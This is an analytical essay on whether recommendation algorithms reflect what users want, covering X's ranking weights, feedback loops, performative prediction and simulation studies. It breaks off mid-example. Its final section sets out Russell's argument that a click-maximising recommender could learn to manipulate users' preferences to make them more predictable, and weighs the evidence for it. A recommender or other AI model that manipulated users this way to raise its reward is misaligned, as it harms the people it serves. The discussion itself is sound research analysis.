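# Do recommendation algorithms reflect what people want, or follow a course of their own?

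## What the question asks and what each answer predicts

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user by predicting how the user will respond to them. These systems choose the posts in a social media feed, the next video on YouTube, the songs in many Spotify playlists and the products on an Amazon page. Researchers first used them in the early 1990s to sort email and news. Amazon began recommending products this way in 1998, and Facebook opened its News Feed in 2006. TikTok, which launched internationally in 2018, filled its main screen almost entirely with recommendations.

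Recommendation algorithms learn from engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. What a person clicks on depends on what they like, but also on what the system showed them, which it selected based on earlier clicks. After a few years, a feed full of political quarrels could mean that the reader enjoys them, that the company profits from them, or that a chance run of clicks in the first week started a pattern that neither intended. Researchers disagree about which explanation best fits the large platforms, partly because they mean different things by "what people want".

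### From candidates to a ranked feed

The recommendation system at X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest to examine because the company has published much of its code. Its design is common: *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), some of whose authors work on large commercial recommenders, describes a general architecture that many real systems share. X has rebuilt its system more than once, so each detail below needs a date.

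When a user opens the feed, the software first gathers candidate posts. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) rebuilt the 2023 version for a simulation. That version collected about 1,500 posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the 2025 version through the published code and found that it collected about 1,700. X's notes to its May 2026 release (X, 2026) describe a newer system. One neural network turns the user's past behaviour into a list of numbers, and another turns each post into a similar list. The posts that best match the user are added to recent posts from followed accounts. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

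A further model then predicts, for each remaining post, the chance that this particular user will take each of fifteen actions. They include liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post and following its author. Four of the fifteen count against the post: "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. The software multiplies each probability *p* by a weight *w* and adds up the products:

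score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*₁₅*p*₁₅

After some adjustments, the posts with the highest scores go to the top.

An invented example shows how much the scores depend on the weights. Post A is a photograph of a harbour. The model predicts a 0.10 chance that the user will like it and a 0.01 chance that they will reply. Post B is a complaint about cyclists, with a 0.02 chance of a like and a 0.05 chance of a reply. The scores below count only likes and replies.

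| Weights | Like | Reply | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.07 | A |
| Replies favoured | 1 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.52 | B |
| X's weights of 2023 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 0.185 | 0.685 | B |
| X's weights of August 2026 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | B |

The user and the predictions are the same in every row. B ranks above A once a reply counts for more than two likes. In the first row, someone who saw only the resulting feed would conclude that this user prefers harbours to arguments about cyclists. In the other three, they would conclude the opposite.

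Li and Gao distinguish predicting a reaction, which is a forecasting task, from deciding how much the reaction is worth, which is a judgment by the platform. This weight can't be checked against the user's behaviour as the forecast can, because nothing in that behaviour determines how many likes a reply is worth. A defender of the platforms might argue that a reply takes effort and so is better evidence that the reader got something out of the post. Li and Gao suppose that X weighted replies heavily for roughly this reason, although people also reply to posts that annoy them.

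The negative weights can reverse the order again. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reviewed the weights that X published on 13 August 2026, including 20 for copying a post's link, −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for a report. Some readers concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, but X clarified the next day that each weight multiplies the predicted chance that this viewer will take the action, not the number of people who have already taken it. Reports need a huge weight because they are on average more than a thousand times less likely than likes. In the example, a one-in-a-thousand chance that our user reports B, which is high given how rare reports are, would lower B's score by 0.234 to 0.026 and return A to first place.

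Adding the products up is also a choice. In a plain sum, enough expected likes can always make up for a lack of expected replies. Li and Gao instead propose a gate that scales down a post's score if too few replies and quotations are predicted. After the sum, X makes further adjustments that are not predictions about the user. Antipov lists a multiplier of 0.75 for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, a falling multiplier for repeated posts by one author, and a boost for little-known authors.

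Published weights also become outdated. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that platforms adjust such weights often, and that Twitter had already changed its own once since publishing them in 2023. The weights seem to have changed again after August 2026. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a platform user's unofficial reading of later code, reports that the weight on a like had risen to 0.708 by late November or soon after, and that the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72.

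Publishing code also doesn't establish what runs on the company's servers. In the 2025 release that Bekavac and Mayer audited, all thirty ranking weights were set to zero by default, so outsiders could see which reactions the system predicted but not which ones raised a post's ranking. The August 2026 release supplied that information, but X still withholds the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, as Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the code a company publishes is the code it uses.

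### The response goes back in

When the feed appears, the user responds and the software logs the response. A reply to the complaint about cyclists becomes part of the user's history, which the model uses when the user next asks for a feed. Less often, engineers retrain the model on all users' logs. Recommendations affect behaviour, and that behaviour then trains the recommender, in a cycle called the feedback loop.

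If B ranked first and A ranked two hundred places lower, the user probably never saw A, so the log contains one reply about cyclists and nothing about harbours. The user may have liked quarrels all along. Or weeks of seeing quarrels may have given the user a taste for them. That would be a preference shift, meaning a change in what a user wants caused by the system's choices. Or the user may have no taste for quarrels and replied only because they had nothing better to do. The log looks the same in all three cases, and a model can predict the next reply correctly without distinguishing between them.

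### What "want" can mean

A revealed preference is one inferred from what a person does, and a stated preference is one the person reports when asked. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) adds considered preferences, which are the choices people would make with adequate information, a wider range of options and enough self-control. Philosophers would say that the person endorses these on reflection. The paper's example is the many users who dislike how morally heated online argument is but keep engaging with posts that outrage them.

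People's clicks can sometimes reflect their considered preferences better than their survey answers do. Someone who clicks on gardening articles may tell a survey that she wants more foreign news because it sounds respectable. Yet with a free afternoon and any newspaper available, she would choose to read about gardening and wouldn't regret it. A gap between feed and survey is therefore evidence of a problem, but its strength depends on the survey question and the conditions in which people answer it.

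*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) formalises the gap between behaviour and preference. It represents users' true preferences as a table of numbers, **R\***, with an entry for each user and item, and the preferences their behaviour reveals as a second table, **R̃**. A platform that sells advertising against engagement has a payoff equal to the sum of the sizes of all the entries in **R̃**. If a group of users agree to give high ratings to items they would honestly have rated at zero, the platform's payoff rises but **R\*** doesn't change. A rise in total engagement therefore can't by itself show that a platform serves its users better.

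Companies know that engagement is a stand-in for what people want. According to *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), staff usually name an outcome they care about, turn it into a metric, and use the metric to adjust the ranking. YouTube did this in 2012 when it moved its ranking from clicks to watch time, reasoning that people often abandon the videos they click on. Watch time is probably the better measure, but people also watch things they wish they hadn't.

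A recommendation system can leave users worse off even if it predicts each person's preferences correctly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forum has 1,000 members and that reading a quarrelsome post gives the reader 1 unit of enjoyment. Each reading also encourages a little more quarrelling, which takes 0.002 units of enjoyment from every member. A member who reads one such post gains 0.998 units, so reading it is a sensible choice, and one the member might endorse after a week's reflection. But if all 1,000 members read one, each gains 1 unit and loses 2, so they are all worse off than if nobody had. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* addresses cases like this when it argues that ranking by each person's short-run engagement reproduces collective failures that most users would have rejected in advance. A better model of individual tastes would not prevent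 the harm, because it results from members acting on those tastes.

The answer can also depend on the level at which researchers measure an outcome. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) sorts 144 articles partly by this level, and separates the variety in one user's consumption from the variety across all users. The two can move in opposite directions. If a recommender gets every reader in a town to add the same unfamiliar novel to their shelf, each shelf becomes more varied while the shelves become more alike.

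### Three views

The modern dispute goes back to the internet activist Eli Pariser, whose 2011 book *The Filter Bubble* warned that personalised filters would enclose each person in a separate world of information. In one demonstration, he asked friends to search Google for "Egypt" during the revolution there. One friend's first page of results featured the uprising prominently, while another's left it out. The journalist Jacob Weisberg tried something similar that year with five acquaintances of differing politics and found hardly any difference in their results. Other critics replied that people choose their own sources and have mostly built any bubble themselves. Both tests were too small to settle the question, and they looked at search results in 2011, which differ greatly from the feeds of 2026. The dispute now has at least three sides.

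The **reflection view** holds that platforms mainly express preferences that users already have. On this view, the algorithm may save people a great deal of searching, but given time they would have found much the same material without it. The worked example poses some difficulty for this view, because the same user gets different feeds under different weights. Its defenders need to add either that companies choose weights that track what users value or that such differences disappear once people start looking for things themselves.

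On the **steering view**, the system's objective or its owner's aims move users away from what they would otherwise choose. If the objective rewards replies and quarrels produce them, the system can move users towards quarrels even if no one at the company likes quarrels. Owners can also intervene on purpose to favour a person or a cause. "Would otherwise choose" is hard to define. Friends, schools and newspapers also change people's tastes, so a shift in preferences doesn't by itself show that anyone has been led astray.

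On the **self-sustaining view**, the loop among users, producers and algorithms follows a course that neither users' preferences nor owners' aims explain. Suppose B narrowly beats A one morning. People who post for an audience notice, and some of them write their own complaints about cyclists, while fewer posts about harbours appear. Users reply to the posts they see, the model learns from the replies, and after a month the platform has a lot of discussion about cyclists that no user asked for and no manager planned. If A had won that morning, the same people might have ended up discussing something else. This dependence on early events is called path dependence.

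Each view can be right about a different part of the same feed. A user's taste might explain why he sees posts about football, the algorithm's objective might explain why those posts are angry, and luck might explain why so many of them come from one person. So it is more useful to ask what each view predicts in a given test than to ask which is true overall.

| Test | Reflection view | Steering view | Self-sustaining view |
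|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the algorithm off | People soon find similar material by other means | Consumption moves back towards what people would have chosen without it | The old pattern largely persists, because habits, follows and producers have adapted to it |
| Start the same population again | The same kinds of item win | The same kinds of item win while the objective stays the same | Different items win |
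| Ask users what they want | Answers roughly match the feed | The feed departs from the answers in the direction of the objective | The feed may depart from the answers in any direction, and the answers may differ between runs |
| Change the objective | Little lasting change in what people seek out | Consumption follows the new objective | Consumption changes in ways the new objective doesn't foretell |

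No row separates all three views. Starting the population again is the best test of the self-sustaining view, but it hardly helps to choose between the other two, since a fixed taste and a fixed objective would each give the same result every time. If switching the algorithm off for a few weeks changes nothing, that could mean the algorithm reflects what people want, or that their habits and follows had already become hard to change. Changing the objective is the most direct test of steering, provided that the test runs long enough. People click on what is in front of them, so a new objective will shift clicks at first under any of the three views.

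The self-sustaining view is hard to test. Three of its four predictions in the table amount to saying that something will happen which the other views don't explain, and predictions that vague are compatible with a lot of evidence. Its one precise prediction, in the second row, can't be tested on Facebook because nobody can restart the platform.

### Compared with what?

Saying that an algorithm changed something means comparing its feed with a baseline, which is another feed or choice. Amplification, the extra exposure that content gets from ranking, can only be measured against a baseline. Studies based only on observing a platform in operation often have none. Pappalardo and colleagues classify these as observational studies, in which a single recommendation principle applies to the whole population. Because there is no group without it, it is hard to show what the recommender caused.

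Researchers who do have a baseline often use posts from followed accounts in chronological order. This baseline is appealing because the user picked the accounts and the order doesn't depend on what the posts say. But recommendations can influence whom a user follows, and the same ranked feed can yield different measures of amplification depending on the baseline. Suppose a user's followed accounts publish 100 posts a day, 40 of them political, and half the posts in her ranked feed are political. Compared with the chronological feed, ranking amplifies politics by a factor of 1.25. If 20 of those 40 political posts come from one account that she follows only because the recommender once showed it to her, removing it leaves 20 political posts out of 80, or 25 per cent, and the factor becomes 2. Compared with a random sample of everything on a platform where 5 per cent of posts are political,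 the factor is 10.

That busy account is a realistic case. Following the author is one of the actions that X's model predicts, and Antipov gives its weight in August 2026 as 4, eight times the weight of a like. The formula therefore favors posts that are likely to lead users to follow more accounts, and experiments on live platforms have found that ranking changes whom people follow. A list of followed accounts that has grown under a recommender for years already reflects some of the recommender's effect, so using the list as a baseline will tend to understate that effect.

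A chronological feed favours accounts that post most often or posted just before the user opened the app. It also includes everything that followed accounts publish, though many people follow some accounts, such as a relative's, out of politeness. On X, switching to the chronological feed removes both the ranking and the posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so either change could explain a difference between the two feeds.

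Random assignment deals with some of this. If researchers give half of a group the ranked feed and half the time-ordered one, the follow lists of the two halves start out alike. But Pappalardo and colleagues point out that such experiments assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome, and on a social platform it does. Someone with the time-ordered feed still reads posts by people who write for the ranked one, and hears from friends about what the ranked feed showed them.

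## Mathematical models and simulations of the feedback loop

Simulations avoid this difficulty. A researcher can run the same simulated population twice, once with a recommender and once without, and people in one run cannot influence people in the other. The researcher can also simulate years of the feedback loop and then restart it from the beginning. However, the researcher has to choose a rule for how people respond to what they see, and much of the result depends on that rule.

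### Interest that changes with exposure

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) reduces the loop to one user and one recommender. An item can be a single video or a whole category such as cookery, and the user's interest in it is a number μ, which is positive if she likes the item and negative if she dislikes it. At each step the recommender shows her a few items and she clicks on some of them. The recommender learns from her clicks, and in this model her interests change too. Her interest in an item at step *t* + 1 depends on her interest at step *t* and on what she was shown and clicked in between.

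Under the simplest rule, each showing multiplies her interest by a fixed factor:

interest(*t* + 1) = (1 + *k*) × interest(*t*)

If she starts with a mild interest of 0.1 in cookery and *k* is 0.05, her interest after 100 showings is 0.1 × 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 13. If *k* is −0.05, so that each showing bores her slightly, it is 0.1 × 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0006. If *k* is 0.05 but she starts at −0.1, she ends at about −13, a strong dislike. Her interest or dislike grows without limit when *k* is above 0 and shrinks towards zero when *k* is between −2 and 0. When *k* is below −2, she alternates between liking and disliking cookery, more strongly each time.

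A recommender that shows cookery at every step raises the first user's interest to 13 in 100 steps. One that picks 5 of 100 categories at random each step shows her cookery about once every 20 steps, so her interest takes about 2,000 steps to reach 13. The user with the negative *k* loses interest under either system. The assumed user dynamics therefore determine whether interest grows without limit, and the recommender affects how quickly that happens.

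Jiang and colleagues call an interest degenerate when it moves arbitrarily far from where it began. They measure the distance as ‖μₜ − μ₀‖, the square root of the sum of the squared changes across all items. Interest is *weakly* degenerate if this distance sooner or later exceeds any given bound, even if it falls back in between (lim sup ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞). It is *strongly* degenerate if the distance eventually stays above any given bound (lim ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞). Both definitions require the condition to hold with probability one.

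Two theorems give conditions under which this happens to an item that the user sees repeatedly. Each showing now changes her interest by a partly random amount, and *F*(μ, 0) is the probability that the change is zero or negative when her interest is at μ. The theorem on weak degeneracy assumes a threshold μ° such that interest at or above it always has some chance of rising, *F*(μ, 0) < 1, and interest at or below it always has some chance of falling, *F*(μ, 0) > 0. (*F* must also be continuous there, which rules out a fixed chance of no change.) The proof uses the fact that interest anywhere inside a band around zero, however wide, has a small but fixed chance of leaving the band through a long enough run of steps in one direction. If the user sees the item forever, there are unlimited chances for such a run to happen.

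The theorem on strong degeneracy adds two conditions. No single step may be larger than some constant *c*, and the average step must be above some positive amount ε when interest is very high and below −ε when it is very low. Interest then goes to plus or minus infinity.

Jiang and colleagues describe these conditions as very mild. For weak degeneracy, they are so mild that the result has little to do with feedback. An interest that rises or falls by coin toss meets them, although nothing reinforces it. So does an interest that always tends back to its old level, as long as the random shocks can be arbitrarily large. The theorem on strong degeneracy does describe runaway taste, but it assumes that people with extreme interests become more extreme on average, which is most of what we want to find out.

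### Five recommenders and the same user

To compare recommenders, Jiang and colleagues simulated a user who was shown five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Her initial interest in each item was a random number between −1 and 1. She clicked on an item with probability 1/(1 + *e*^−μ), where μ was her current interest in it, so she clicked half the time if her interest was 0 and about 95 per cent of the time if it was 3. A click added δ to her interest in the item, and a showing without a click subtracted δ. Each item had its own δ, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01. The table ranks the recommenders by how fast her interests changed, averaged over 30 runs.

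| Speed of drift | Recommender | How it chose the five items |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | Optimal oracle | The largest values of δ, so the interests that clicks strengthen fastest |
| 2 | Oracle | The user's five strongest current interests, which it could read exactly |
| 3 | Thompson sampling | A random draw from its uncertain estimate of each item's click rate, highest draws first |
| 4 | Upper confidence bound | Estimated click rate plus a bonus for items it had seldom shown |
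| Slowest | Random | By lot |

The oracle's place in this list is hard to reconcile with the reflection view, because the oracle scores items by the user's current interests without error, yet changes those interests faster than the systems that have to estimate them. Under every recommender except the random one, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five. Adding a little noise to the oracle's scores sped up the drift, because it led the oracle to recommend items with a larger δ than those it had originally ranked highest. Adding more noise slowed the drift again. The next section considers whether real systems come to favour items with large δ because changed users click more.

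Random recommendation also moved the user's interests, in both directions and much more slowly. A random feed is not a neutral baseline in this model, because any exposure changes the user. If the researchers drew δ as they describe, about half the items had a negative δ, so a click lowered interest and a miss raised it, which pulls interest in those items back towards zero. Jiang and colleagues state that interest in every item goes to infinity, but their theorem on strong degeneracy doesn't cover these items, because they don't meet its condition about outward steps.

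Their best remedies were continued random exploration and a pool of items that grows at least in proportion to time. With enough new items, the recommender never has to show any one of them very often. This works less well against repeated topics than against repeated videos. A large platform receives new football videos every minute, so it can keep showing a fan football indefinitely without repeating a video.

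The simulation used only synthetic data. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody observes interest directly and that researchers would need a good proxy for it. They also treated items as independent, so watching cookery videos could not increase a user's interest in gardening, and they did not include other users in the model.

### When a prediction changes what it predicts

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of predictions that influence the outcomes they are supposed to forecast, which they call performative. In one of their examples, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Another example is recommendations, which shape people's preferences and therefore what they consume.

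In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution *D*, and training finds the parameters θ that give the smallest average error on it. In performative prediction the distribution depends on the model in use, so it becomes *D*(θ). Engineers usually respond to changing data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues write this as

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the smallest average error on data from *D*(θₜ)

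A model is performatively *stable* if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back.

Their illustration is a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The same idea can be shown with clicks, using invented numbers. Before a platform has any recommender, one group of users clicks on 60 per cent of the sports posts they see and another group on 40 per cent. The model predicts a click rate of 0.5 + θ for the keener group and 0.5 − θ for the other. The old data give θ = 0.1, which is exactly right. But the platform then shows more sport to the keener group, which makes them keener still. In this example, a forecast of θ raises the keener group's true click rate by 0.3 × θ and lowers the other group's by the same amount.

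The keener group's rate rises to 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.63. Retraining therefore gives θ = 0.13, which raises the rate to 0.639, and the next round raises it to about 0.642. The process settles at θ = 0.1/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.143. The model then predicts 64.3 per cent for one group and 35.7 per cent for the other, and users click at exactly those rates, so further retraining changes nothing. Before the model was introduced, the rates were 60 and 40 per cent. A stable, accurate model therefore reflects users' preferences under its own influence, which can differ from their preferences without it.

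The difference between people's tastes and the stable click rates may be small. If the strength of the feedback were 0.05 instead of 0.3, the stable rates would be about 60.5 and 39.5 per cent, and a defender of the reflection view could fairly call that a reflection. But as with the reply about cyclists, the log is consistent with either explanation, because a rate of 64.3 per cent could come from a taste of 60 per cent with strong feedback or from a taste of 64.3 per cent with none. To tell them apart, the company has to compare click rates under different models. In the example, raising θ from 0.1 to 0.13 raised the rate by 0.009, and dividing 0.009 by 0.03 gives the feedback strength of 0.3. On a real platform, elections, seasons and new users also change click rates between retrainings, so a company needs an experiment to isolate the model's effect.

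Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the error function is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point) and if similar models produce sufficiently similar data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining can keep changing the model for ever. The error functions of neural networks aren't generally bowl-shaped, but *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that later work showed convergence for some neural networks.

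Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, dropped the smoothness conditions for cases in which a forecast affects the outcome but not the user's recorded characteristics. He proved that, however the forecasts affect outcomes, a learner can always efficiently find forecasts that are right on average, both overall and within each of a large collection of groups. To an observer, such a predictor looks like a very good one that has no influence on the data.

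Accurate forecasts can also be worthless. In the extreme case, the platform places each post according to its forecast and users click purely according to placement, so the chance of a click always equals the forecast and every forecast is correct. A system that predicts a 50 per cent chance for everybody is then correct but does not distinguish between users. A system that picks half the users at random and predicts 100 per cent for them and zero for the rest is also correct, although no user had any preference to discover. Perdomo proved more generally that forecasts can pass every such test of accuracy and still explain none of the variation in what people do. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a related example, in which methods that look for a stable model arrive at the one with the largest error when each model's error is measured on the data it generates.

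Real users don't click purely according to placement, but this extreme case shows that a platform can predict its users' clicks well without knowing what they want. Accurate prediction is therefore not enough to establish that recommendations reflect what people want.

### Markets of simulated shoppers

When a system has many users, one person's purchases also train the model that serves another. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) describes an early simulation of such a system. Algorithmic confounding is the feedback loop's effect on the training data. In the simulation, users became more alike and got less value from what they consumed.

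*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulates a larger market, starting from the real purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers who volunteered their records for 2018 to 2022. The items are 1,561 product categories, such as coffee and vitamins. The recommenders are standard research algorithms, not Amazon's own. The researchers trained each algorithm on the first months of purchases, then ran it for 24 simulated months. Each simulated customer bought as many items on a given day as the real one had. After every month, the researchers retrained the algorithm on recent purchases, including simulated ones.

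The key setting is the adoption rate, η, which is the probability that a shopper takes an item from the recommender's list of 20. Otherwise, the shopper chooses without the recommender.

Barlacchi and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly and approaches 1 when one item accounts for nearly all of them. They calculated it for each shopper's basket and for the whole market. They measured the similarity between two shoppers with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both have bought divided by the number that at least one of them has bought. Two shoppers who each bought from ten categories, with five in common, score 5/15, or 0.33.

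As adoption rose, individual baskets became more varied while the market as a whole usually became more concentrated, a combination researchers call the diversity paradox. This can happen, for example, when everyone in a town adds the same unfamiliar novel to their shelf.

*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with eight algorithms on two datasets. One covered 1,021 of the Amazon customers from 2018 to 2020, and the other 366 users of the music service Last.fm from 2006 to 2008, with 9,254 artists as the items. The table compares full adoption with no adoption at the end of the 24 months, for the algorithms that differed most.

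| Simulation | Algorithm | Variety within each user's consumption | Variety across the whole market | Similarity between users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, Amazon | LightGCN | Up a little (Gini down about 11%) | Down 28% | Up 110% |
| 2025, Amazon | NeuMF | Up most (Gini down 35%) | About the same | Down 33% |
| 2026, Amazon | SpectralCF | Among the smallest gains | Down (Gini from 0.71 to 0.95) | More than doubled |
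| 2026, Last.fm | ItemKNN | Up most | Higher than with the other algorithms | Down slightly |

LightGCN and NeuMF started with the same customers and purchases. LightGCN ended up recommending only the 20 most popular categories. NeuMF raised purchases across nearly the whole range and was also the most accurate of the algorithms at predicting real purchases, so accuracy and variety need not conflict. The researchers had tuned both for accuracy, without trying to make LightGCN's shoppers more alike. How less popular goods fared in the simulation therefore depended on technical details of the algorithm that no one had chosen for that purpose. This fits the self-sustaining view better than an explanation based on owners' aims.

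It is harder to use these results against the reflection view, because of how the simulated shoppers choose when they choose alone. Their candidates are a mixture: 40 per cent are items popular with everyone, 40 per cent are the shopper's own most frequent purchases, and 20 per cent are random items that are new to them. The chance of picking an item rises with its utility, *V*:

*V* = *c* + *G* × log(1 + *s*) + λ/(1 + *s*) + noise

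Here *s* is the item's popularity among all shoppers and *G* is the Gini coefficient of the shopper's own purchases. The number λ sets the size of a bonus for rare items, and *c* is the shopper's average number of purchases. Since *c* is the same for every item, it doesn't affect the choice, which depends only on popularity, rarity and chance. The formula has no term for whether the shopper likes coffee, and personal taste enters only through the candidates drawn from past purchases. Barlacchi and colleagues call the rule a structured null model, a baseline a little more realistic than random choice. That description is reasonable, but a model whose shoppers have so little taste of their own can't be used to test whether a recommender leads people away from their tastes.

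### Does variety shrink over time?

The 2026 paper's main claim is that the gain in individual variety is an illusion. In its simulated markets, individual baskets became steadily more concentrated from month to month, with every algorithm and in both sets of data. Adoption changed the starting level of concentration but not the upward trend. The paper concludes that the feedback loop gradually narrows what each person consumes.

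The researchers report the narrowing at every adoption rate they tested, including zero. When nobody follows the recommendations, the recommender can't be narrowing consumption. The loop that remains at η = 0 runs through popularity and habit, which the researchers wrote into the choice rule.

The measure may also account for some of the narrowing. Barlacchi and colleagues define it using the number of times a user has consumed each item in their history, which suggests that the counts accumulate. Suppose a shopper buys coffee four times a month and one new product each month. After one month the counts are 4 and 1, and the Gini coefficient is 0.30. After a year they are 48 for coffee and 1 for each of twelve other products, and the coefficient is 0.72. By this measure the shopper has become much less adventurous, though their habits have not changed. Similarity between users can also grow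 because people with longer histories have had more chances to buy the same thing.

The comparison across adoption rates is sounder for judging the recommender because every market in it has run for the same 24 months, although the paper cautions against it. Its weakness, which the paper also points out, is that the individual Gini coefficient can fall when artists gain hardly any new listeners. This happened with SpectralCF in the Last.fm simulation, where users only divided their time more evenly among artists they already played.

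### A social network of language models

A formula can simulate shoppers, but it is a poor model of someone reading a political argument. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, used language models instead. They created 500 agents with backgrounds from the American National Election Studies, a large survey of voters, and had a language model (GPT-4o-mini in the main runs) decide each agent's actions. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen agent could write a post about a news headline, repost something or follow someone.

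About 92 per cent of follows linked agents in the same political group, based on the network's average E–I index of −0.84 (the share of ties between groups minus the share within them). A tenth of the agents had 75 to 80 per cent of the followers, and a tenth of the posts got 90 per cent of the reposts. Strong partisans had slightly more followers, with a correlation of 0.11.

Larooij and Törnberg's simulation included a crude recommender, although they write that all this arose "in the absence of recommendation algorithms" and others have repeated the result in that form. They describe a feed that showed each agent ten posts, five from accounts it followed and five that the system picked from high-engagement posts by accounts it didn't follow. The system had no personalisation and no model of the user, but it did have a feedback loop, because reposts increased a post's exposure, which led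 to more reposts.

One of the six changes they tested was a chronological version of the network, which removed this ranking and ordered the five posts from strangers by time posted. The table shows the effect of each change, averaged over five runs.

| Feed | Followers of the most-followed agent | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 203 | |
| Chronological | 56 | Clustering by party no weaker; partisans' advantage in reach larger |
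| Less-reposted posts first | 132 | No measurable effect on clustering or on partisans' advantage |
| More posts from the other party | 188 | Little change |
| Empathetic and reasoned posts first | 168 | Clustering slightly weaker (−0.74); partisans' advantage much smaller |
| Follower and repost counts hidden | 190 | More following and reposting |
| Biographies hidden | 192 | Little change |

With the chronological feed, the Gini coefficient for followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51, and for reposts from 0.94 to 0.73. So in this model the ranking produced a large part of the concentration of attention. Removing the ranking did not eliminate clustering by party, and neither did any other change. Larooij and Törnberg attribute the clustering to the way agents repost. A repost introduces the original author to new readers, some of whom follow that author, so partisan reposting builds a partisan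 network, which then determines what agents see next. That would be a self-sustaining process, but agents who simply prefer their own side would also produce the clustering, as the reflection view predicts.

Across the five runs of the original feed, the Gini coefficient for followers stayed between 0.82 and 0.84, so the degree of inequality hardly depends on chance. These figures don't show whether the same agents would gain the most followers each time. Repeated experiments with human subjects were designed to answer that question about path dependence.

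Larooij and Törnberg tested changes more drastic than any company would accept, so they treat the effects as upper limits on what such reforms could achieve in reality. That follows only if real users respond no more strongly than the simulated agents do. If the agents are more stubbornly partisan than real users, showing people more posts from the other side could have a larger effect on a real platform than it did in the simulation.

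### Whether simulated users behave like people

A language model given a one-paragraph biography of a Republican may play a more consistent Republican than the voter whose survey answers supplied it. The title of a 2024 paper by Chang and colleagues, cited in *IntervenSim* (2026), gives some reason to suspect this: *LLMs generate structurally realistic social networks but overestimate political homophily*. Homophily is the tendency to connect with people like oneself. Larooij and Törnberg got the same general patterns with two other language models, so their result isn't a quirk of one product. All three models could still share a bias, perhaps because they were trained on much the same text.

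*From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) tests how sensitive such simulations are to the way researchers specify the personas, and argues that this choice drives the polarization. If so, two teams could simulate the same platform with the same feed and disagree about whether it divides people, because one team wrote cruder personas.

Direct comparisons with real users are rarer. *Agent-Based Modelling Meets Generative AI in Social Network Simulations* (2024) compared language-model agents with the Twitter users they were imitating, in conversations about the 2020 American election. The agents discussed the same main topics as the real users but wrote far fewer original tweets. This mismatch is serious for a study of feedback loops, because how much people post and repost determines what the recommender has to rank.

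Simpler choice rules have the same problem. Barlacchi and colleagues cite work by Zeng and colleagues (2020) which found that predictions about diversity change significantly with the assumed model of behaviour. In one of the models compared, people weigh all the options, and in another they think less thoroughly. Barlacchi and colleagues acknowledge that their own rule leaves out price, brand loyalty and the wish for novelty. A shopper who gets tired of coffee would behave like the user with a negative *k*, and a simulation of such shoppers might show variety increasing.

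The best support for the market simulations is a controlled experiment on an online shop, in which Lee and Hosanagar (2018) found that a "customers also bought" recommender made individual purchases more varied but total sales less varied. Barlacchi and colleagues obtained the same pattern with nearly all their simulated algorithms. The experiment makes the pattern more credible, but it doesn't confirm the rule that produced it in the simulation, since other rules could produce it too. It also doesn't test the simulated results for the second year.

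A more convincing simulation would fit its choice rule to people's behavior under one recommender, then predict how the same people behaved under another. Researchers outside the companies seldom have the data for that. They could at least vary the rule and see which results still hold, but even this is slow with language-model agents. Each run of 500 agents took Larooij and Törnberg several hours, which they say limited how many settings they could explore.

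## Whether recommenders are rewarded for changing their users

In their simulation, Jiang and colleagues gave one recommender information about which of the user's interests clicks would strengthen most. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book on keeping AI under human control, that a real system can learn something similar on its own. According to Russell, the way to maximise clicks is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they already like. He wrote that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he counted the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

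Russell is right only if three conditions hold: changing users brings in more clicks than serving them as they are, the training method can find this strategy, and the systems that companies run use it. The evidence for each condition is weaker than for the one before. If all three hold, the steering view is correct in a strong form, because the objective moves users in a direction that nobody at the company chose.

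### How far ahead the system counts

In an invented example, a recommender shows a user one of two items in each round. Item A gets 0.5 clicks on average every time. Item B gets 0.3 the first time but changes the user, so it gets 0.9 in each later round.

| Rounds counted | Clicks from A | Clicks from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
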